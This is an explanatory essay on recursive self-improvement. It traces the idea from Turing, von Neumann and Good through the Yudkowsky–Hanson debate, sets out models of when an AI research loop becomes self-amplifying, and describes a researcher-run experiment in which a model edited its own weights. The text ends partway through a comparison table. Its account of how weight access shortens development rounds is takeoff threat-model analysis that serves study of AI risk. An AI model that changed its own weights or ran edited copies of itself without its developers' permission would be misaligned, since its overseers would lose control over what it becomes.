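# Recursive self-improvement and access to a model's own weights

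## The argument and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is improvement by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that also makes the system better at improving itself further. The idea is almost as old as the computer. Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist who surveyed work on self-improving software, called it a dream of the field since its beginnings. People who study the risks of AI care about it mainly because it could happen quickly. If every improvement led to a bigger one, a system could go from ordinary ability to far beyond human ability in the time its makers take to write up an experiment. In the best-known version of the argument, the system gets this speed by reading and rewriting its own program. Most of what a current system can do depends on its weights, a huge table of numbers, so for these systems the argument is largely about access to the weights.

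### Weights, code, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as the next word. Programmers write the code, which sets the order in which numbers are multiplied, added up and passed along. The weights are the numbers used in the multiplications, and nobody writes them by hand. A large language model has billions of them. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill a file of 140 gigabytes, while the code that runs the network may be a few hundred lines long.

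A model's weights start out random, and training sets their values. A training program feeds the network an example, such as a sentence with the last word hidden, and compares the network's guess with the real word. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. This procedure, called gradient descent, runs over trillions of words, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. Engineers choose the data and the settings and decide when to stop.

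Inference is the use of the finished network. The chips read the weights, compute the next word, add it to the text and start again. This cycle doesn't change the weights. A chatbot remembers a user's name halfway through a conversation because the earlier text goes back in as input each time, so the name is lost if the conversation is deleted.

A deployed model normally has no way to change itself. It only produces output, and another program must act on that output before any file changes. Developers do give models such programs, for instance a tool that runs commands, but they ordinarily run the tool on a different machine from the one that holds the weights. Even if the model could reach the weights file, it would need permission to read and change it, and some way to get a server to run the changed copy. Anyone who downloads an openly published model can do all of this with it, but a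 model hosted by a company usually can't do any of it to itself. Its weights stay the same until the company trains a new version and swaps the files.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for fast self-improvement needs the following:

1. Designing AI systems is a cognitive task, so a system with enough cognitive ability can do it.
2. The system can read and change whatever in it does the designing, which means its code and its weights.
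3. A change that makes the system more capable also makes it better at finding the next change.
4. These gains outrun the rising difficulty of finding more, once the easy improvements have gone.
5. Each round is short, because the system needs nobody else to carry it out.

If all five hold, the system's ability grows at an accelerating rate, and it surpasses any system that depends on people to retrain it.

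Access to weights is what premise 2 requires when the system is a neural network. It also affects premise 5, since a system that can edit its weights and run the result need not wait for a team to schedule a training run. It only partly affects premise 4. Access does not change how quickly good ideas run out, but it might let a system find improvements that take little effort and are hard to reach any other way, which would delay the point at which growing difficulty outweighs the gains. Access does not affect premises 1 and 3, because they concern ability, and a system too weak to design AI would still be too weak if it could access its own weights.

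Strong gains can also occur without short rounds, and the reverse. If the gains don't outpace the difficulty of further improvement, quick rounds only bring the system to its ceiling sooner. If they do but each round takes years, progress compounds at a pace people can follow, much as economic growth has.

### Turing, von Neumann and Good

Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced what is now the Turing test, rejected the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He argued that a machine might help to make up its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and that it could observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to serve some purpose better. He expected this in the near future. He also asked how a machine's rules can change if fixed rules govern the machine. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, and suggested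 a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Neural networks fit that description rather well, since training changes the weights but not the code.

Later in the same paper Turing discussed Lady Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people order it to do. He suggested that an idea put into a machine might be like a neutron entering an atomic pile (an early reactor) of less than critical size, where it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds seemed to him "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few seemed supercritical, and an idea presented to one of those may grow into a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He did not claim to have shown that it could, and he described the passage as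 one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". He was bolder the following year, in a 1951 text that predicted thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas.

The mathematician John von Neumann had described a threshold of his own in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He asked whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself, by which he meant able to do more difficult and involved things. He found convincing arguments for both answers. Living things have done it, since today's organisms descend from far simpler ones. But a machine tool must contain a full description of what it builds, plus instructions for assembling it, so the tool ought to be more complicated than its product.

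To resolve the contradiction, von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among simple parts of a dozen or two kinds, which it could pick up and join. One can design such an automaton to reproduce itself, which shows that a product need not be less complicated than its maker. He concluded that there is a minimum size, probably millions of parts, below which every product is simpler than its maker. Above that size, each automaton can make others with higher potential than its own, and the process can become "explosive". He admitted that he could not yet define complication properly, so the threshold was a conjecture. It does answer one easy objection to premise 1, that a designer cannot design anything better than itself.

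I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, put the argument together. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an explosion would then clearly occur. In his famous 1965 statement, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make. Good added a condition that quotations often omit, though Gizmodo includes it: "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

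Good defined his machine so that premise 1 is true, and it follows that the machine can design a better one. But he did not say how much better the new machine would be or how long designing it would take. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a series of machines can level off even if each is better than the last, as happens when each improvement is half the size of the one before.

None of these texts makes the explosion depend on a machine that edits itself. Von Neumann's automata assemble other automata. Turing discussed both machines that modify their programs and minds that go supercritical, but he never connected the two ideas. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but declined to guess what principles the designs would follow. Machines could design such successors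 without changing their own workings.

### Seed AI

The premise about self-access became prominent through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who began writing on the subject around 2000. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum he founded, credits him with the term and defines a seed AI as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and improve from there. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) lists "recursive self-enhancement" among several reasons why an AI might pass the human level very quickly, including that it could add computing hardware and that transistors run faster than neurons.

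On the mailing list SL4, Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak cases he had in mind, the improvements came from an outside process that was already powerful and did not become stronger over the period. Ordinary learning is weak in this sense. A strongly self-improving system changes the process that improves it. He concluded that the record of weak self-improvement cannot guarantee that a strong process will grow even exponentially in its early stages, or that its growth will stay below exponential later.

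The seed AI in these writings is a conventional program, with parts that a programmer designed and could explain. An earlier version of LessWrong's *Seed AI* said that neural networks "may have a much harder time" improving themselves than systems built for the purpose. Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and the industry did go on to build neural networks. Unlike source code, which has named functions and comments, a weight file contains billions of unlabelled numbers. Whether a model can usefully edit those numbers has to be tested by experiment, and researchers began running such experiments in earnest in 2026.

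An earlier program, EURISKO, had already tested access alone. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built it in the early 1980s from rules of thumb, including rules for inventing and revising rules. It could apply these to themselves, so premise 2 held almost completely. EURISKO designed a fleet that won a war-game championship, and it improved some of its own rules. Then the improvements stopped, even though Lenat was removing bad rules by hand. Yudkowsky thought they stopped because the program lacked the understanding to search efficiently for good changes. It had access but lacked the ability that premises 1 and 3 require.

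### The comparison with Fermi's pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) returns to Turing's atomic pile and works through it with numbers. It describes the first human-made critical reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A neutron strikes a uranium atom, the atom splits and releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. The key quantity is the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to.

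Suppose k is 0.9. One neutron leads to an average of 0.9 neutrons in the next generation, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the chain adds up to 1/(1 − k), or ten neutrons. At k = 0.99 it adds up to a hundred. The total is still finite, which is why the readings on Fermi's instruments climbed and then levelled off each time his team pulled the control rod out a little further. Once k passes 1, the sum has no limit. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the trace would not level off. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

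The factor that day was 1.0006. Smyth gives the same figure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. At that value a doubling takes about 1,150 generations, so two minutes per doubling means that an average generation lasted around a tenth of a second. That is very slow for neutrons, and it happened because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission come out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, some 1,200 times faster, with the same k. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a later book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, puts the difference between a useful reactor and an exploding one at about 0.65%.

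So a chain reaction has two separate properties: how many further events each event causes, and how soon they follow. For AI, the first corresponds to premises 3 and 4 and the second to premise 5. People who must approve, schedule and run each round of training are a little like delayed neutrons, in that the loop goes at their pace if it cannot sustain itself without them.

A self-improving program can easily have a k below 1. Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If running it on itself makes it 20% faster, and it uses the saved time to find more speed-ups, the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. His 2013 paper gave a more extreme case, in which returns to thinking rise only with the logarithm of the effort. There, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 6.908 (in natural logarithms), and reinvesting that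 gain raises it only to 6.915, where it levels off. He compared this "fizzle" with two other outcomes, one in which k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and another in which prompt k is far above 1 and a single system quickly outpaces the rest.

The pile helps clarify the question but is not evidence about the answer. Yudkowsky added that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to predict which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, whereas in 2013 nobody knew the value of k for AI research or even how to measure it. Economists have since proposed a formula for the threshold.

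### Why humans counted as weakly recursive

People have long used their inventions to make further inventions. Yudkowsky thought this loop was different from recursive self-improvement, and weaker, because the inventions did not improve the brain itself. Farming, science and computers gave people more food, more knowledge and better tools, but nobody could use these to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

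In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained the difference with a parable about money. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Total earnings after t years go from 100,000t to 100,500t, so growth is still linear. If the same person instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holding grows exponentially, as 100,000e^(0.04t), because every extra dollar raises earning power again, whereas the single bond raised it only once.

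Yudkowsky then applied the idea to computer chips. Intel's engineers use computers to design better computers, but he guessed that giving them machines from ten years earlier or ten years later would change the doubling time of computing power, then about eighteen months, by only a month or so. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they design, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling. Their next eighteen months of work would then take nine calendar months, and the next eighteen would take four and a half. Together with the first eighteen months, these shrinking periods add up to 36 months, by which time the number of doublings would be infinite.

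If chip speed grows as e^y, where y is the engineers' cumulative thinking time, then running the engineers on their own chips gives dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite time C. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, and Yudkowsky called the scenario not the tiniest bit realistic. He used it to show that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers."

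The contrast is mathematically sound, but how far it applies to real research depends on Yudkowsky's guess about Intel, and he acknowledged that he did not work there. One commenter objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware at all. If that is right, the ordinary loop through tools was already stronger than Yudkowsky assumed, and self-rewriting is less special than he claimed.

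### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, pressed this point in a debate with Yudkowsky on their blogs in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange; "foom" was their word for a sudden, local leap in an AI's ability. Hanson began by noting that some tools help improve others, and that this chain of help can form a loop. When the loop is short and the help is strong, a whole set of tools may improve together very fast. He argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually fade, and he counted no more than three in history that did much to change the growth rate of the world economy. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that planned to improve its tools in secret until it could take over most industries, and to consider what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance of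 succeeding.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They had a long head start and a clear idea of where computing was going. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which mostly build up across a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would be an exception.

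Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better mouse did not speed up Engelbart's engineering enough to produce the further improvements that would keep the process going. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, "He wasn't running on his own chips". Hanson thought the word "recursive" was being used in two senses. If it means accelerating growth, whether an AI that redesigns itself would be recursive is an open question. If it means a loop of factors that encourage one another, plenty of such loops exist and many of them never accelerate. Yudkowsky answered by defining recursion as taking a process whose output depends on time and making its rate of progress depend on its accumulated output instead. He conceded that this can slow a process down as well as speed it up, when returns diminish quickly enough. A summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*,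 from 1 December 2008, includes the stronger claim that a capable process turned on itself should either flatline or "FOOM", and that progress at anything like a human pace is very unlikely.

The definition answers Hanson's objection to the word, but not his objection about how such systems would behave. Recursion can fizzle under this definition, so calling a system recursive doesn't predict what it will do. Hanson's point about small insights also challenges premise 5. A system with full access to its own weights may still need new chips, fresh data or the results of other people's experiments, and while it waits for those, its improvements come no more promptly than Engelbart's did. Many copies of one system might supply the small insights among themselves, but then the improvement that Yudkowsky attributed to self-rewriting would come from the copies. The disagreement rested on how much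 further improvement one improvement brings and how long it takes to arrive, and neither man had measured these.

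## The condition for a self-amplifying loop

Whether a loop of improvements grows or dies out depends on two opposing effects. A better AI system makes AI research more productive, but each advance also uses up some of the easier ideas. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines these effects in one equation and works out where they balance. The equation describes a whole research operation, including its people, computers and testing procedures. It therefore applies whether a model rewrites itself, designs a successor (a separate model that takes over its work) or only helps engineers do either.

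### Following one small improvement

Burtsev measures capability in the equation by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. Capability, x, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which that cost has fallen. If the cost of every task halves, x rises by 0.69. A rise of 0.01 means that the tasks cost about 1% less, which we will call a 1% improvement.

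Four quantities then describe the loop:

- The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which a 1% improvement would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- The surviving share, χ (chi), is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that makes it through the development pipeline. Ideas that fail their tests, or that wait for chips nobody has free, lower it.
- The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a 1% improvement makes the next stretch of research less productive, because the easier ideas have gone.
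- The cycle delay, τ (tau), is the time between an improvement in a system and its return as better research by the improved system.

Suppose a laboratory has a stroke of luck and gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Call its lead ξ (xi), and let v be the speed at which x is rising. Being ahead has a cost, since the laboratory meets the harder problems sooner. Its progress slows by a fraction σξ, so the lead shrinks at a rate of vσξ. The lead also makes research more productive by a fraction χaξ, which adds vχaξ, but only after the cycle delay. Together these give

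dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vχa·ξ(t − τ)

With no feedback, a lead that shrinks at the rate vσ lasts 1/(vσ) years on average. During that time it produces new lead at the rate vχa. Multiplying the two cancels v, and the result is the reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

This is how much new lead each unit of lead produces over its lifetime, so it corresponds to k in Fermi's pile and also has a threshold of 1.

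To find how fast a lead grows or fades, Burtsev looked for solutions proportional to exp(λt), where λ (lambda) is a growth rate per year. Putting that into the equation, with σR in place of χa, gives

λ + vσ = vσR·exp(−λτ)

The factor exp(−λτ) appears because the feedback arriving today comes from the lead τ years ago. When R is above 1, the right-hand side is larger at λ = 0. As λ increases, the left-hand side rises without limit and the right-hand side does not, so the two sides are equal at some positive λ, and the lead grows. When R is below 1, the right-hand side is smaller at λ = 0 and stays smaller at every positive λ, so the lead dies away. The equation also has complex solutions, which describe oscillating leads, and these also die away when R is below 1.

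As an example with invented numbers, let a = 1.5, χ = 0.6 and σ = 0.6. Then R is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If x rises by 1 a year and the cycle delay is half a year, λ is about 0.21 and the lead doubles every 3.3 years. If χ falls to 0.3, so that only 30% of the gain survives the pipeline, R drops to 0.75 and λ to about −0.12, and the lead halves roughly every 5.7 years. The models are equally good at research in both cases, but the organisation uses less of what they produce in the second.

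### The same threshold as an elasticity

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also derives this threshold, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. The paper's central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computation.

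Higher efficiency affects further progress in two ways. There is a direct loop, since what researchers already know can make the next discovery easier or harder. There is also a loop through AI capability, in which better algorithms yield more capable models and those models do better research. Let d be the elasticity of progress to existing efficiency, p the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and q the elasticity of progress to capability. With the number of researchers and the supply of computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

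d + p × q > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a proportion of A. If A is 1% higher, the amount added each month must also be 1% higher to keep the percentage growth rate constant. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 the percentage rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues call the case above 1 "self-sustaining acceleration".

If d = 0.4, p = 1.5 and q = 0.6, then d + pq = 1.3, so doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^1.3, or about 2.46. Each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last, so if the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9.7 and 7.9. If q is only 0.3, the sum falls to 0.85 and the three doublings take 12, 13.3 and 14.8 months.

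These numbers describe the same two cases as before. Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange their condition by dividing the loop through capability by 1 − d. In the first case, this gives 0.9/(1 − 0.4) = 1.5, which is the value of R. If x is the logarithm of A and there is no delay, then 1 − d is the hardening rate σ, and p × q is the surviving gain χa.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates a version of the test with a simple example. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and 2 of those are reinvested, so inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs reach 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to keep growth at the same rate. If output has more than doubled, growth speeds up.

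Several groups arrive at the same threshold, which gives more confidence in the algebra but doesn't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on. In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the economists called the response of algorithmic progress to model capability (q in the example) the most uncertain link. The group's own rough calibration puts today's loop below the threshold.

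### Why speed is a poor guide

The speed of progress, v, cancels out of R. A laboratory that triples its budget may move three times as fast while each improvement still produces less further improvement than its own size. Extra money can raise R indirectly, for instance by relieving a chip shortage that was delaying good ideas, which raises χ. So a steep rise on a benchmark is weak evidence that a loop is supercritical (R above 1).

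Burtsev ran simulations that differ only in the recursive gain. In all of them, he set today's capability at 0 and the limit of the current research approach at 1. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly broad competence at valuable tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), a much higher level of performance, at 0.8. The surviving share starts at a half and rises with capability, and the cycle delay is half a year. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

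| Scenario in Burtsev | Gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates mean little, because Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the gains to show a range of behaviour, but comparing the runs is still useful. In the smooth-scaling run, R never gets near 1, yet feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years. In the weak case, R barely passes 1, for a limited stretch, and feedback almost halves the wait for AGI. The threshold at R = 1 separates improvements that eventually fade from improvements that eventually grow, but over a few years a loop just below it would be hard to tell apart from one just above it.

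Slightly above the threshold, growth can be very slow. With the speed, delay and hardening rate of the worked case and R at 1.05, λ is about 0.023 and a lead takes 30 years to double. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements as arriving at random moments, with each one making the next arrive sooner in a supercritical loop. The randomness doesn't move the threshold, but it makes the acceleration harder to see. If each improvement raises the rate of arrival by 1%, the paper's formula implies that an observer who accepts a 5% chance of error would need to see about 70 improvements to tell acceleration from a steady pace, and by then the pace would have doubled. This assumes that the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the original rate exactly, which nobody watching the AI industry does.

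R depends on how much a bit more capability helps, how much of that help survives and how fast the problems are getting harder, so the threshold isn't a particular level of intelligence. A fairly modest system could take part in a supercritical loop if its laboratory tested and adopted its ideas efficiently, while R could stay below 1 for a brilliant system if its proposals had to wait for chips.

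### How a supercritical period ends

R can fall as well as rise. In Burtsev's simulations the hardening rate is 2/(1 − x), so it starts at 2, reaches 4 at the AGI mark and 10 at the ASI mark, and rises without limit as x nears 1. Unless the surviving gain also rises without limit, R must eventually fall below 1. In the weak scenario the loop is supercritical only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the capability scale, well before the AGI mark. In the rapid scenario it stays supercritical until about 0.87, past both marks. Capability gained during a supercritical period remains after the period ends. A new architecture or training method could raise the capability limit, which would lower the hardening rate and might start another supercritical period.

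Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" for a different reason. AI will probably help much more with some parts of model development than with others. If training a model involves two necessary processes, each taking half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if the improved process ends up needing no computation at all. Feedback can be strong at first and then weaken as the other process comes to account for nearly all of the computation. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

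The loop could also weaken if there are too few ways to divide up the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams doing the same work achieve hardly more than one. Extra AI researchers are useful only if someone can split the research into different tasks, run them in parallel and combine the results. Standard growth models assume this is always possible. If methods for dividing research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may come later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research could raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these cases applies.

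### Loops that add up across laboratories

The loop described so far runs inside one organisation, but laboratories also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's models. Suppose that two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, and that an improvement at either one also produces 0.4 of its size in improvement at the other. If both make an improvement of the same size, each then gains a further improvement 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as large, so the pair is supercritical even though neither laboratory is on its own.

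For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these figures in a table with a row for each receiver and a column for each source. The loop amplifies itself if the table's spectral radius, the factor by which each pass through the table eventually multiplies a quantity, exceeds 1. He simulated an open network, in which every laboratory was below 1 on its own but ideas travelled freely, and a closed one with strong internal loops and little exchange. The open network took 2.8 years to get from AGI to ASI and the closed one 6.1, even though he gave the open one 20% less research effort and a longer cycle delay. Because he also chose how strongly ideas travel, the simulation shows only that shared progress could matter this much. A company that measures R only internally could therefore miss a loop that runs through several laboratories.

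Loops of different kinds combine in a similar way. In the economic loop, better AI earns revenue, which buys chips and data, which make better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. "Singularity" is a technical term here for something stronger than acceleration.

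### Acceleration without an explosion

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes kinds of growth that people often confuse. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same amount of time. In super-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. In what he calls singular growth, capability passes every finite level before a particular date.

In the usual growth equation, dA/dt = kA^n, accelerating growth always reaches infinity in a finite time. Here k is a constant and n is the total elasticity from the condition above. For any n greater than 1, the doublings shorten so fast that their total length is finite. In the worked case, with n = 1.3, infinitely many doublings fit into 64 months. Ord shows that this link between acceleration and a finite-time explosion comes from the equation's particular form. If dA/dt = A·log(A), growth accelerates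 forever, as an exponential of an exponential, but takes an infinite time to reach infinity.

The time needed for each round makes a larger difference. In the equation dA/dt = A², every gain feeds back instantly, and A grows from 1 to infinity by time 1. If the gains instead come in steps, with A² added at the end of each round, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. But only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A therefore can't reach infinity in finite time, however strong the feedback is, as long as rounds never get shorter than some fixed minimum.

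*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the exact requirement for a finite-time explosion, which is that the delays of all the rounds add up to a finite time while the improvements add up to infinity. Delays of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this requirement, which is why Yudkowsky's imaginary chip engineers reached infinity in a finite time. Delays of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't meet it, because their sum grows without limit.

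The other models give the same result. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay prevents blow-up in their model, though the logarithm of capability still grows exponentially, at a long-run rate of ln(R)/τ. Burtsev gets the same expression as the limit of λ when research becomes extremely fast. With R at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, a lead can't double more often than about every ten months, however much money and computing power a laboratory adds. Only a shorter cycle or a higher R can raise that limit.

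Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring the delay close to zero. Redesigning a scaffold (the ordinary code, prompts and tools around a model) may take seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. In one path he finds plausible, progress is exponential at a human pace, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. He doesn't find this comforting, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

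His analysis also implies that an elasticity measured above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the feedback. Whether growth accelerates at all can depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same objection applies to Burtsev's threshold. He fixes the scale by defining x through costs, and a loop that is supercritical on that scale may not be supercritical on another.

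### What access to the weights could change

Weight access could affect three of the four quantities. The recursive gain, a, might rise because editing a network is another kind of research. A system allowed to read its weights could look for the cause of a mistake, and one allowed to write to them could try to fix it. A more capable system could make more use of either kind of access.

The surviving share, χ, could rise if a system can put an improvement straight into a working model, because the improvement might otherwise miss the next training run or never get an engineer's attention. It could also fall, for example if an edit fixes arithmetic but damages reading and so doesn't survive. Burtsev notes that a highly autonomous process can have a low χ when its results fail evaluation, and that one involving many people can have a high χ if they check and adopt good work efficiently.

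The cycle delay, τ, is the most obvious candidate, provided that the system is also allowed to run the changed copy. A shorter delay makes an already supercritical loop grow faster, but it cannot make a subcritical loop supercritical, because τ does not appear in R.

The hardening rate, σ, is the rising difficulty described in premise 4. Access lowers it only if editing weights makes possible improvements that ordinary training cannot reach. Whether such improvements exist depends on how neural networks work, so granting access cannot change it, and the system would use up the easy ones too. Without such a discovery, access can push a loop over the threshold only through a or χ. With the worked case's gain and hardening rate, the loop crosses the threshold when more than 40% of the gain remains after the pipeline, regardless of the delay.

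## How weight access could make each round faster

Burtsev's simulations used a half-year cycle delay, τ, that was plausible but not measured. Access to weights can shorten this delay only by removing or speeding up particular steps, and some of the slowest steps depend little on who is allowed to edit the weights.

### An ordinary round of development

A round begins with ideas that developers try on small models before committing to a large one. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, wants every decision to be testable through "ladders" and ablations. A ladder is a series of increasingly large models with the same design, which helps show whether an advantage will last at full scale. An ablation removes one ingredient to find out what it contributed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe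 the run that produces the released model as the last step of a long and expensive search. Along the way, companies generate artificial training data and train models that they never release.

The main training run, called pre-training, comes next. MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked figures suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the training time of leading language models has risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that the trend would reach around 2027.

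Post-training then turns a network that predicts text into one that follows instructions and works through problems. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), post-training was still far shorter than pre-training but seemed to be getting longer and more important for capability.

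After that, testers examine what the model can do and whether it is safe to release. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and worked on it actively for three of them, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. According to AEF-1, a 2025 standard quoted in the same article, a substantially new system often needs at least 20 business days of evaluation. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers report having days where they used to have weeks, and researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

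OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the steps after pre-training took about twice as long as pre-training. But the cycle delay ends when the company's own researchers and AI agents start working with the new model, which may be months before the public release.

People still make many of the decisions in between. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, says humans still choose which part of the code an AI should improve (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). AI writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but Yang says the developers have to check it line by line.

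### A round with access to the weights

In weight-space programming, a language model reads and writes a network's weights by reasoning about them, with no gradient-based training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, ran rounds of this kind on Qwen3.5-27B, an openly published model with 27 billion weights. They gave the model tools to write Python code that loaded its weights and saved new values, to request runs of the edited or unedited network on practice problems, and to request the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The Python session could not run the network, so the model was limited to the 20 runs that the researchers allowed.

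In one session, limited to two and a half hours, the model received its own graded answers to 256 maths problems. About 80% had hit the token limit before reaching a conclusion, but 96% of the finished ones were right, so the model decided that its reasoning was sound but took too long to conclude. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, and tried edits that weakened the pattern separating them in one of the last layers. Most of these edits made it worse in tests, and it dropped them. It then weakened a similar pattern by 5% in two matrices (tables of weights) in a much earlier layer. The model did better with this edit in three tests in a row, and submitted it.

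The two kinds of round compare like this:

| Step | Ordinary round | Round with weight access | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an idea | People and AI agents study results and propose changes | The model studies its own errors and internals | Remains |
| Experiments | Train a series of small models | Edit a copy and run it, in minutes | Shrinks |
| Pre-training | About three months for GPT-4, longer since | None | Vanishes |
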